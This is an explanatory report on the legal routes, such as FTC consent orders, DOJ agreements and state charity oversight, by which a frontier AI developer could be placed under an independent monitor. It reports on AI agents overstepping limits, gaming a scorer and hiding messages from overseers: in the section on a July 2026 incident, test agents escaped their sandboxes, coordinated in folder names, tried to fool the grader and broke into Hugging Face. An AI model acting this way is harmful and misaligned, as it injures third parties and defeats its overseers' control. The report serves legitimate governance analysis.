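# Legal routes by which an AI developer could come under an independent monitor

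## What is an independent monitor, and what must happen before one is imposed?

An independent monitor is an outsider with the power to check whether a company keeps its obligations and to report the findings to an authority. That power comes from a court order, a settlement or another binding agreement, and the monitor usually serves for several years. American prosecutors, regulators and judges have put monitors into companies after bribery, fraud and price-fixing. In *Independent Monitorships, Corporate Culture, and the Limits of Compliance Reform*, the law professor Martinez (2026) describes monitors as extraordinary interventions for cases where trust in a firm's own governance has broken down.

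In 2026, it became a practical question whether a monitor could be placed inside a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and their competitors test their models for dangerous abilities and promise safeguards, but they do most of this voluntarily, and outsiders largely see what the companies choose to show them. As far as public reporting up to 4 December 2026 shows, no developer is under an independent monitor for AI safety. But pressure is growing. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and California has sued OpenAI.

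### Monitors and other outside reviewers

In a memorandum on civil settlements, the Department of Justice uses "monitor" for any third party whose job is to check compliance, even if the settlement calls them a "trustee" or "auditor". It is therefore more useful to ask who appoints the outsider, who pays, who receives the reports, what the outsider may see, and whether the outsider can order the company to do anything than to rely on the title. The usual answers are below, though individual orders depart from them.

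| Outsider | Who appoints | Who pays | Who receives the reports | What the outsider may see | Power to give orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent monitor | A court, or the company and an authority together | The company | The authority, and normally the company | Whatever the order or agreement opens up: typically documents, staff and sites | None; the authority can act on a refusal |
| Independent assessor (FTC privacy and security orders) | The company, often with FTC approval | The company | The company and the FTC | Evidence about the privacy or security programme, at set intervals | None |
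| Independent auditor | Usually the company | The company | The company; sometimes a regulator or the public | Evidence bearing on stated criteria | None; the auditor gives an opinion |
| Independent compliance consultant (settlements with the Securities and Exchange Commission, SEC) | The company, if SEC staff do not object | The company | The company and SEC staff | The controls that the settlement covers | Often some in practice, because many settlements bind the company to adopt the recommendations or an agreed alternative |
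| Technical committee (competition judgments) | The parties or the court, as the judgment provides | Usually the defendant | The government plaintiffs, sometimes the court | Technical material, which can include source code | None; the plaintiffs can return to court |
| Monitoring trustee (chiefly European competition cases) | The company, with the authority's approval | The company | The competition authority | Information about the remedy or commitment | Little; the authority enforces |
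| Regulator's inspector | The regulator, from its own staff or agents | The public, or industry through fees | The regulator | Whatever the statute lets an inspector enter, copy or test | The regulator has whatever powers the statute grants |

Companies pay for nearly everyone on this list except the inspector, so independence has to come from how the monitor is selected. Lippes Mathias' *The Future of Monitorships* presents company payment as one reason governments like monitorships, since it spares public budgets. As acting Deputy Attorney General, Morford (2008) set out the protections for federal prosecutors in *Selection and Use of Monitors in Deferred Prosecution Agreements and Non-Prosecution Agreements*. The monitor is not an employee or agent of the company or the government, and does not act as the company's lawyer. Where practicable, the two sides consider at least three qualified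 candidates. The government should turn down anyone whose ties to the company would lead a reasonable person to question their impartiality, and the company promises not to employ the monitor for at least a year after the job ends. Morford also accepted that technical or scientific experts may suit some assignments better than lawyers, which would plainly matter at an AI company.

Unlike a consultant, a monitor reports to an authority, but it can only recommend changes. Under Morford's principles, the company may decline a recommendation, but the monitor, the company or both should then report the refusal and the reasons for it, and prosecutors may consider this when deciding whether the company has kept its agreement. Two years later, the Department of Justice added that an agreement should explain what role the Department could play in disputes between the monitor and the company.

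The scope of a monitor's job depends on the violation. Morford wanted a monitor's responsibilities to be no broader than necessary to reduce the risk of the same misconduct happening again, and he did not want monitors to investigate the past for its own sake. This is probably the most important limit for AI safety. If an AI company settles a case about how it handled personal data, the monitor would naturally check how it handles personal data, and may have no authority to examine how it tests a model for hacking ability.

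Even within that limit, the work varies widely. NYU's *What Does it Mean to be a Monitor?* contrasts the monitor at Herbalife, a seller of nutrition products, who had a fairly clear-cut list of settlement terms to check, with the corporate compliance monitor, who looks for the root cause of misconduct. At an AI developer, a monitor like Herbalife's might confirm that test systems have no route to the internet. A root-cause monitor would also ask why staff let a test continue after an alarm. Root-cause work is harder to write into an order and much harder to staff.

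### Duty, authority and leverage

Public alarm does not produce a monitor. Three conditions have to hold together, and they apply to every legal route into an AI company.

Before a monitor can be imposed, the company must at least arguably have broken a legal duty set by a statute, an earlier order, a contract or a common-law rule. A possible breach is enough, because companies often settle without admitting anything. A dangerous practice that breaches no such duty is not enough, because there is no legal claim to settle.

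Imposing a monitor also requires an authority with the power to order or negotiate oversight. A court can order it within its power to grant remedies, and a prosecutor or regulator can make it a condition of ending a case. A research institute or a group of worried employees does not have this power, even with strong evidence.

The authority also needs enough leverage to make the company prefer a monitor to the alternative, which might be a conviction, a long trial, a heavy penalty or the loss of government business. Officials must also be willing to use that leverage. In May 2025 the head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division issued new criteria for monitors in *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (Galeotti, 2025). Foley & Lardner's *DOJ Criminal Division Updates (Part 1)* (2025) explains that prosecutors there now impose a monitor only when they consider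 one necessary, and that they keep the assignment narrow. Morgan Lewis' *US Department of Justice Releases New Corporate Monitor Policy* (2025) identifies cost limits and regular meetings between company, monitor and prosecutors as the most notable changes. The policy covers only the Criminal Division, but a company facing that division can now cite the division's own rules to argue against having any monitor.

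In a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file a criminal charge in court, then suspend the case while the company meets agreed conditions for a fixed period. Those conditions can include a monitor. If the company complies, prosecutors drop the charge. Otherwise they can go ahead with the case, and they may already have the monitor's reports. (In a non-prosecution agreement, prosecutors file no charge and the parties keep the agreement between themselves.) In 2005, the drug maker Bristol-Myers Squibb agreed to select and retain a monitor, subject to approval by the US Attorney's Office in New Jersey. Epstein Becker Green's *Monitoring the Monitor*, an older article that discusses the case, put the share of such agreements with a monitor at about 40 per cent, so even then many companies reached agreements without one.

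Monitors come mostly from settlements, not judgments. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's introduction to Martinez's article, monitors were once largely special masters whom courts appointed in public-law litigation, and have since become routine in corporate settlements with the Justice Department and the SEC. Incentives explain most of the change. A company that settles avoids a finding of guilt or liability, which private plaintiffs could use against it, and gets a say in who the monitor is, what they examine and when they leave. The authority avoids the risk of losing at trial and can bargain for reforms that a judge might not order. A judge who orders a monitor over the company's objection has to tie the remedy to the violation the plaintiffs proved, and then supervise an unwilling defendant.

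Judges sometimes impose monitors. In 2013 a federal judge appointed one for Apple after finding that it had conspired to raise the price of e-books, and Apple challenged the monitor in the appeals court. A criminal conviction can also lead to a monitor. *Selection of Monitors in Antitrust Division Criminal Cases* (Assefi, 2025) set a procedure that includes cases in which the Justice Department's antitrust lawyers recommend a candidate to the court or its probation office. But an authority that wants a monitor in place within months will usually try to negotiate one.

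### Safety frameworks and the problem of voluntary promises

For AI safety, the legal duty is often the hard part to establish. Developers have made most of their promises in published policies called safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. A typical framework lists the dangerous capabilities the developer tests for, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or carrying out cyberattacks, sets a threshold for each, and commits the company to stronger safeguards once a model crosses it. The company writes the framework, decides whether it has complied, and can change the text.

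Breaking a promise of this kind is not in itself unlawful. A contract requires an exchange between parties, and a company does not ordinarily create an enforceable contract with the public by posting a policy on its website. American law also has no general rule that a company must follow its own policies.

The broken promise can still matter as evidence that the company broke some other duty. If a developer tells customers that it contains its models securely and it does not, the statement may be deceptive under consumer law, which covers material statements or omissions likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. If it tells investors the same thing, securities law may apply. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* took roughly this approach in November 2026, alleging that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal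 policies and that its public assurances about safeguards were therefore misleading.

A legislature can also close the gap directly. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, so ignoring the framework can violate the statute. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state. However, the duty to follow a framework is only as demanding as the framework itself, which the developer still writes.

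### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is an AI model connected to tools so that it can carry out a task over many steps.) The two detailed accounts, both from 26 August 2026, are OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, carried out that investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

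The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to learn the models' full ability. It ran the test inside sandboxes, isolated computer environments that should have kept the agents off the internet and apart from each other. The two models tested were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and which did most of the damage. The weak point was Artifactory, a service the agents could use to install software packages.

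OpenAI had several warnings before the Hugging Face breach. In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for each other in Artifactory, and by 26 May some had used a flaw in it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this around the same time. On 26 June agents obtained administrator credentials for Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it. On 4 July the volume of agent activity caused an Artifactory outage. OpenAI took the compromised installation offline, put fixes in place, and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise at the time that agents had been communicating through a message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*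 (2026) described this as a failure to act on several warning signs.

On 8 July agents built a new message board, this time hiding messages in the names of folders. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. An unintended fault in the test had made many of the agents' tasks impossible to solve as set, and these agents began working on ways to fool the automatic scorer. They also got onto the public internet through another unknown flaw in Artifactory. On 10 July one agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board.

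The main attack ran from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI found that its agents had run code on 41 of the production workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets, gained the equivalent of administrator access to one connected computing cluster, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single worker to high-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. METR counted about 700 agents taking part. Its researchers concluded that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the scorer worked, and less at stealing the answers.

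OpenAI did not notice the intrusion while it was happening. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July, and OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. On 19 July an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside the company's research systems, with no apparent link to Hugging Face. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, contacted Hugging Face, and learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials after its own breach. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server during its investigation. OpenAI (2026) made the matter public on 21 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model.

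The order of these events is already in dispute. California's lawyers write that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack, but OpenAI says in its report that its own alert came before its conversation with Hugging Face. In both accounts, OpenAI recognised its agents' part in the attack a week after the attack ended.

Both accounts depend heavily on OpenAI. METR's team spent six days on the company's premises and took no fee, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free computing credits for its experiments. OpenAI limited the review to 26 June to 13 July, and METR concentrated on the last week of that period. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also reported this restriction. The review excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for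 repair. OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the basic terms of the engagement, although METR stated that, apart from redactions it noted, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. METR also said that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some judgement calls in the drafting, but it stood by its findings. These limits do not make the report unreliable, and it is unusually detailed. But an order or agreement would set a monitor's scope, the findings would go to an authority, and the monitor's main task would probably be to examine missed alarms and promised repairs.

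### Outside oversight as of December 2026

The frontier developers' closest arrangements to a monitor are ones they entered voluntarily. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House accord on AI safety. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe its contents as voluntary commitments, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls the approach self-regulatory. On 3 December, the White House announced that the companies would each hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

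An auditor whom the company hires under a voluntary accord, however thorough, is an independent monitor only if an order or binding agreement also lets an authority receive the findings and act on them. The announcement mentioned a review by a committee of each company's own board, with a target date of 31 January 2027, but it did not mention a regulator or court.

OpenAI has gone further on access. On 16 November it signed agreements with four research organisations, including METR, to work inside the company as embedded evaluators. These are outside researchers to whom a developer voluntarily gives access to its internal models, data and staff. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of organisations but argued that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. No court or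 regulator required the pledge, and none is responsible for enforcing it.

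## Could the FTC impose a monitor over misleading safety claims?

Consumer law offers the most direct path from a voluntary safety promise to a binding order. The FTC can sue a developer whose promise misled consumers about something that mattered to them, even if the developer had no duty to make the promise. A settlement can then require outside checks for 20 years. An independent assessor usually carries them out, though at Herbalife the FTC obtained something much closer to a monitor.

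### What counts as deception

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money. A company also needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim when it makes the claim. A developer that advertises a safeguard as tested without running the tests can therefore break the law even if the safeguard turns out to work.

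Unfairness is a separate ground that requires no false statement. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. For AI agents that escape a test, deception is probably the easier case to bring. An unfairness case would require the FTC to show substantial injury to consumers, and the main known victim in July 2026 was another company, Hugging Face.

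### Testing a promise from OpenAI's framework

A promise in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework makes a good test case. OpenAI promises that before it deploys a model that reaches the "High" capability level, it will have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. For a model at the "Critical" level, it promises such safeguards during development as well.

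The promise is partly a claim of fact, since OpenAI either had a particular safeguard running on launch day or did not. Whether the safeguard "sufficiently" reduced the risk is closer to an opinion, and the framework leaves that decision to OpenAI. The promise is also about future conduct, but this is less of an obstacle than it might seem, because a company that publishes a standing policy implies that it follows the policy. The FTC has brought privacy cases on that basis since the late 1990s.

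It is less clear that the promise reaches consumers. The framework is a long technical document, and few ChatGPT users will have read it. But few people read privacy policies either, and the FTC enforces those. Developers also repeat their safety claims in launch announcements and in material for business customers. Misleading a business customer can be enough for the FTC to act. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 over false claims to customers about an AI-powered marketing service.

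Materiality is likely to be the hardest element to prove. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, but a company can rebut the presumption. A bank giving an AI agent access to its systems plainly cares whether the developer can contain its agents. It is harder to argue that someone chose one chatbot over another because of its safeguards against biological weapons, since those safeguards mostly protect people other than the buyer and deception law focuses on how claims affect buyers.

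Finally, the FTC would have to show that the promise was false or misleading. Good evidence would be a launch that went ahead without a required safeguard, or internal test results that contradicted a public statement. The July intrusion is weaker evidence because the model that did most of the damage was unreleased, so the promise about safeguards before deployment did not clearly cover it. The FTC would need to rely on the promise about development, which applies only if the model had reached the "Critical" level, or on a clearer statement about how OpenAI secures its tests.

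A case based on the framework alone therefore looks possible but narrow. It would be stronger if the FTC could also cite a sales document that made the same promise in simpler words.

### Are voluntary commitments enforceable?

The argument for enforcement is that Section 5 has always covered voluntary statements as well as required ones. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) bars Facebook from misrepresenting whether it complies with any privacy or security programme run by a government or a self-regulatory body, including the EU-US Privacy Shield. Companies joined Privacy Shield by choice, but once they told the public that they followed its rules, the FTC could treat that statement like any other factual claim. The same reasoning could apply to a developer that tells customers it complies with the White House accord or with its own safety framework.

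Developers can reply that their frameworks are aspirational, and many of the sentences do contain words such as "aim", "expect" or "sufficiently". This defence works well for the vague sentences but badly for the specific ones. Developers can also point out that a framework is open to revision, but a revision does not excuse a breach that happened while the old text was still public. In 2004 the FTC charged Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading products, after it changed its privacy policy and applied the new terms to data it had collected under the old ones.

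A more serious objection is that frameworks are addressed to policymakers and researchers. A paper about how society should manage AI risk is not obviously an advertisement, and the First Amendment protects policy debate more strongly than commercial speech. The FTC would respond by looking at where else the company used the claim. It could probably act on a sentence on a product page, even though the same sentence in a policy paper may be outside its authority.

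Enforcement could also discourage developers from making specific safety promises. If a specific promise creates liability and a vague one does not, lawyers will advise developers to publish vague ones. A developer could also avoid misrepresenting its promises by making none. State laws that require developers to publish a framework and prohibit false statements about safety reduce this problem, because developers can't stay silent.

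### From a demand for documents to a penalty

An FTC case usually begins with a civil investigative demand, which, like a subpoena, can require documents, written answers and testimony. A company can ask the FTC to narrow or cancel the demand. If the company refuses to comply, the FTC has to go to federal court to enforce it. Receiving a demand does not mean the company has broken the law, and many investigations end without a case.

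If the staff think they have found a violation, they draft a complaint. They may show the draft to the company first, as they did with Facebook, which gives the two sides a basis for negotiation. The commissioners then vote on whether there is "reason to believe" that the company broke the law. If they vote to sue, the case goes either to the FTC's own administrative process or to a federal court. A company that settles accepts a consent order, typically without admitting the allegations. In an administrative settlement, the FTC publishes the proposed order for public comment before making it final.

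A first deception case normally brings no civil penalty. The FTC's power to recover money also shrank in 2021, when the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the agency could not use its main court route to get money back for consumers. The larger threat comes once an order is in force, because each violation can then cost more than $50,000, and every day of a continuing violation can count separately.

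Facebook's 2012 order barred misrepresentations about privacy and required a comprehensive privacy programme, according to the FTC (2024). In 2019 the government alleged that Facebook had broken that order and misled users about how it would use their phone numbers. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) set the penalty at $5 billion. A federal judge approved the settlement in April 2020, and the FTC then replaced the old order with a much stricter one. An AI developer with no earlier FTC order would start where Facebook was in 2012, so the FTC would have less leverage over it than it had over Facebook in 2019.

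### What Facebook's assessor could see and do

Under the 2020 order, Facebook chooses the assessor, but an FTC enforcement official must approve the choice. The Department of Justice has the same right of approval. An independent privacy committee of Facebook's board must also agree to the choice, and Facebook cannot remove the assessor without its vote. The initial assessment covered the first 180 days of the new privacy programme. After that, the assessor reports on each two-year period until the order is 20 years old.

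The assessor must decide whether Facebook has put the programme in place, judge how well each part works, and identify gaps. The assessor's report must list the evidence behind these findings and explain why it is enough. No finding may rest mainly on what management told the assessor. Facebook must disclose all material facts and hand over everything relevant, except what it can reasonably claim is legally privileged. The FTC can ask for the assessor's own documents, and the assessor cannot withhold them as privileged or trade secrets.

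These terms are much stronger than those METR accepted for its review at OpenAI. But the privilege exception could matter a great deal at an AI company, because lawyers often run the internal investigation after a serious incident, and the company may then claim that the findings are privileged.

The order provides for some oversight between assessments. Each quarter the assessor receives a report on Facebook's privacy reviews of new products and meets the board committee, partly without management in the room. Facebook must report certain misuses of data affecting 500 or more users to the assessor and the FTC within 30 days, and keep updating the report until it has fixed the problem. Its chief executive certifies compliance every quarter. The FTC can demand documents and sworn testimony directly, and interview any employee who agrees to talk.

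The law firm Kelley Drye (2019) pointed out that the FTC had already required regular independent evaluations in another data-security case earlier that year, but it considered it exceptional for both the FTC and the Justice Department to review Facebook's data incidents. It thought the Justice Department's involvement would help because the FTC has limited staff and money for this work. Those limits would be a bigger problem in AI safety, where the FTC would need people who can judge a technical report about model evaluations.

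An AI version of these terms could require the company to review each model for dangerous capabilities before release, report every serious containment failure within 30 days, and give the assessor the evidence. Facebook's assessor must use procedures "generally accepted in the profession". Privacy assessors have established procedures, but AI safety evaluators are still arguing about theirs, so it is unclear what an assessor would test against. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring the medical laboratory LabMD to run a reasonable data-security programme, because the order did not specify what the company had to do. An order to run a reasonable AI safety programme could fail for the same reason if a developer challenged it. A developer that settles would normally give up the right to challenge the order, as Facebook did, but the FTC would still need clear terms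 to prove a breach.

In July 2016, Herbalife agreed to pay $200 million and restructure how it paid its distributors, after the FTC alleged that it had misled them about their likely earnings. The federal court order also required Herbalife to pay for an independent compliance auditor for seven years to check whether it followed the new rules. The auditor was in substance an independent monitor. The term was much shorter than Facebook's 20 years, but the auditor followed compliance throughout instead of returning every two years. The Herbalife model seems more useful than Facebook's for containment and incident response, where a failure can unfold in days.

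### How well the assessments worked

The older Facebook assessments performed badly in the most important case, that of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained Facebook users' data. PwC, the accounting firm that carried out the assessments under the 2012 order, reported in 2017 that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. Its review covered December 2015, when Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica had the data. The 2020 order's limits on how far assessors can rely on management look like a response to this kind of failure.

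The first assessment under the new order was tougher. Protiviti (2021), a consulting firm, addressed its report to Facebook's chief privacy officer, with a copy to the board committee. In the redacted portion that MLex obtained, Protiviti praised Facebook's investment and called the programme "logical and appropriately comprehensive", but it also found gaps and weaknesses and concluded that the programme needed substantial additional work. In its covering letter, Facebook emphasised the favourable parts and called the order a watershed for the company.

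Outsiders could not judge much of this. According to MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*, the public copy had multiple paragraphs blacked out, even where the assessor listed the documents it had reviewed. Meta, Facebook's parent, told MLex that the FTC had decided on the redactions with input from the company and the assessor. An AI safety assessment would probably be redacted at least as heavily, since it could describe trade secrets and ways to misuse a model.

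The FTC used the findings in May 2023, when it alleged that Facebook had violated the 2020 order. Appel (2023) reported that the alleged violations came to light after the independent assessment. The FTC's *Proposed Decision and Order* would have tightened the terms again, barring Meta from launching new or modified products until the assessor confirmed in writing that its privacy programme had no material gaps. Meta went to court to stop the proceeding. A similar term at an AI company would come close to giving an outsider a veto over model releases, which is far more power than assessors normally have.

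So the assessor found real problems and the regulator acted on them, but almost two years passed between Protiviti's report and the FTC's allegations. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face about two months after leaving their first notes in Artifactory. An assessment on Facebook's timetable could have explained that failure afterwards, but only the incident reports and quarterly meetings would have had much chance of catching it early.

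### What earlier AI cases required

The FTC's AI cases have mostly ended without outside review of the AI itself.

| Order | Main allegation | Outside review |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook (2020) | Broke an earlier privacy order and misled users | Yes, of the privacy programme, every two years for 20 years |
| Herbalife (2016) | Misled distributors about earnings and paid them through an unfair structure | Yes, of the new business rules, for seven years |
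| Rite Aid (2023) | Used facial recognition unfairly and broke an earlier data-security order | Yes, but of information security |
| Workado (2025) | Claimed 98% accuracy without adequate evidence | No |
| Rytr (2024, set aside in 2025) | Offered a tool that could generate fake reviews | No |

The FTC's case against Rite Aid comes closest to an AI safety case. The pharmacy chain used facial recognition to spot suspected shoplifters, but the system wrongly flagged customers, and staff then followed or accused some of them. The FTC banned Rite Aid from using the technology for surveillance in its stores for five years. The order required independent assessments of the security of customers' personal information, but it made Rite Aid itself, rather than an outside assessor, responsible for testing any later facial recognition system.

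Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate, but testing on general-purpose text put the figure at 53 per cent. The FTC had a very strong deception case because the claim was specific and the test result contradicted it. The remedy was correspondingly narrow. Workado had to stop making unsupported claims, keep evidence for any new ones and send compliance reports to the FTC. If the FTC treats a false safety claim as an advertising problem, an AI developer could receive a similar order and respond by just removing the claim.

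The Rytr case raised doubts about whether AI orders would last. Rytr offered a writing assistant that could produce detailed customer reviews from very little input. In 2024 the FTC barred it from offering that service, over the objections of Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now chairman. About a year later, in December 2025, the FTC under Ferguson set the order aside. It said that the original complaint had not met the legal requirements of Section 5 and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation.

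### The 2026 investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. It had opened the investigation that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). The confirmation came one day after the White House accord (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026).

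*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that METR is also part of the investigation. That makes it awkward to use evaluators like METR as assessors. METR has some of the relevant experience, but the FTC may not want to approve an organisation whose work it is examining.

On 14 October, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the demands sought marketing materials, privacy policies, and documents about security incidents and safeguards. Curi's source said the focus was possible consumer-protection violations and expected the FTC to send demands to third-party AI organisations later. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands to CBS News, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. On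 the same day, eight states sued OpenAI under their own consumer laws.

Marketing materials would show what the companies told customers, and the incident records could show whether it was true. Investigators would need both to build a deception case or to rule one out, so the document demands do not reveal which way the staff are leaning.

The investigation moved to testimony on 26 October. In *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, Curi (2026) reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other, unnamed AI companies. Anthropic was pitching its initial public offering to investors that day. It warned them that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. A company about to sell shares has a strong reason to resolve an investigation quickly, so the offering may give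 the FTC some of the leverage that its penalty powers don't provide.

As of 4 November the FTC had announced no formal action against either company, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). The same article said Ferguson told Reuters in September that companies should answer for harm their chatbots cause, and that reviews of the logs had shown the systems following instructions, not acting on their own. If that is his view, he is unlikely to accept the defence that the model was to blame. His view could also lead the FTC towards a case about careless instructions and poor supervision, which would be a better basis for outside review than a case about one misleading sentence.

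### The proposed policy on AI accuracy

Before the October demands, the FTC was pursuing a quite different theory of AI deception. In the summer of 2026, it proposed a policy statement on what it called the suppression of accuracy in AI systems. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* summarises the FTC's warning that companies risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states. The legal risk is greatest when the developer does not clearly disclose the change, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026).

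Critics objected to the FTC deciding what counts as accurate. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argued that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, they urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal and concentrate on protecting consumers. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) compared the proposal with the FTC's 1978 plan to limit advertising of sugary food to children, after which Congress cut back the agency's powers.

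The proposal has both advantages and drawbacks for AI safety. It shows that the current FTC is willing to apply deception law to how a developer shapes its model, including undisclosed changes. But an assessor appointed after such a case would check whether outputs were accurate or secretly altered, and would have no obvious reason to look at containment or cyber capabilities. The proposal could also make developers more nervous about changing a model's behaviour to satisfy a state law.

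### Would this Commission impose a long order?

Two commissioners currently make the FTC's decisions. Ferguson and Mark Meador voted 2-0 in October 2026 to order nine companies to explain their personalised pricing, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study* (2026). Both are Republicans, and the administration they serve under has favoured self-policing for AI. Ferguson also co-chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which in Engadget's view was aimed more at US industry leadership than at regulation.

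The Rytr case is the best evidence that the current commissioners would avoid a long order. But in that case the FTC had restricted a product because of what its users might do with it. Ferguson had objected to that theory from the beginning, and a case about a developer's own false statements would not depend on it. The FTC has also kept using assessors under his chairmanship. In May 2025 it finalised an order against the web-hosting company GoDaddy over poor security and misleading claims about it. The order requires a security programme and an independent assessment every two years. The case began under the previous leadership, but Ferguson's FTC chose to complete it.

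GoDaddy is therefore probably a better guide than Rytr to what OpenAI or Anthropic might face. If the FTC presents the 2026 incidents as security failures that contradicted public assurances, it would be almost routine for it to order a security programme and an assessor who reviews it every two years. The assessor could check access controls, test isolation, alerts and incident response, which covers much of what went wrong in July. The assessor would cover dangerous-capability testing and model release decisions only if the FTC negotiated a wider safety programme, which it has never done with a frontier developer. Even a 20-year order might not last, since a later Commission could reopen it, as the current one did with Rytr's.

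## What oversight did attorneys general gain from OpenAI's 2025 restructuring?

The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained safety commitments from OpenAI in October 2025 without suing, because the company needed them not to oppose its corporate restructuring. The FTC, by contrast, would have to build a case before it could bind OpenAI to anything on safety. OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general cover who appoints its directors, how those directors decide safety questions and who can stop a model's release, but they leave nearly all of the checking to the directors themselves.

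### Why California and Delaware had a say

OpenAI's founders incorporated it in Delaware in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. In 2019 the nonprofit launched a commercial subsidiary to raise money, and kept control of it. The directors of a charity must use its assets for its stated purpose. The people it is meant to benefit usually can't sue if the directors fail to do this, so state attorneys general are responsible for enforcing that duty.

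California's authority comes from a statute on supervising charities, which also covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets there. Delaware has authority because OpenAI is incorporated there. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, here "all of humanity".

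Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024, when news emerged that OpenAI planned to restructure. That December OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose. The nonprofit would have lost control of the business and become a philanthropy for causes such as health and education. Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed for changes, and in May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would keep control of the new corporation.

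Charity law therefore gave the attorneys general the duty, authority and leverage that outside oversight needs. The duty also directly concerned safety, which is rare. Investors wanted the deal badly. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, a newsletter account from the day of the announcement, noted that SoftBank had just approved its remaining $22.5 billion of investment. OpenAI had some leverage too, since its executives had privately suggested that the company might leave California if it did not get its way. Even so, few officials will have a better opportunity to ask for a monitor, and the two attorneys general settled for something weaker.

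### What OpenAI agreed with California

The California Department of Justice (2025) and OpenAI's nonprofit, the Foundation, set out their terms in a memorandum of understanding dated 27 October 2025. The Foundation alone appoints the corporation's directors, through a special class of shares, and it can remove them. The corporation needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or sell material assets.

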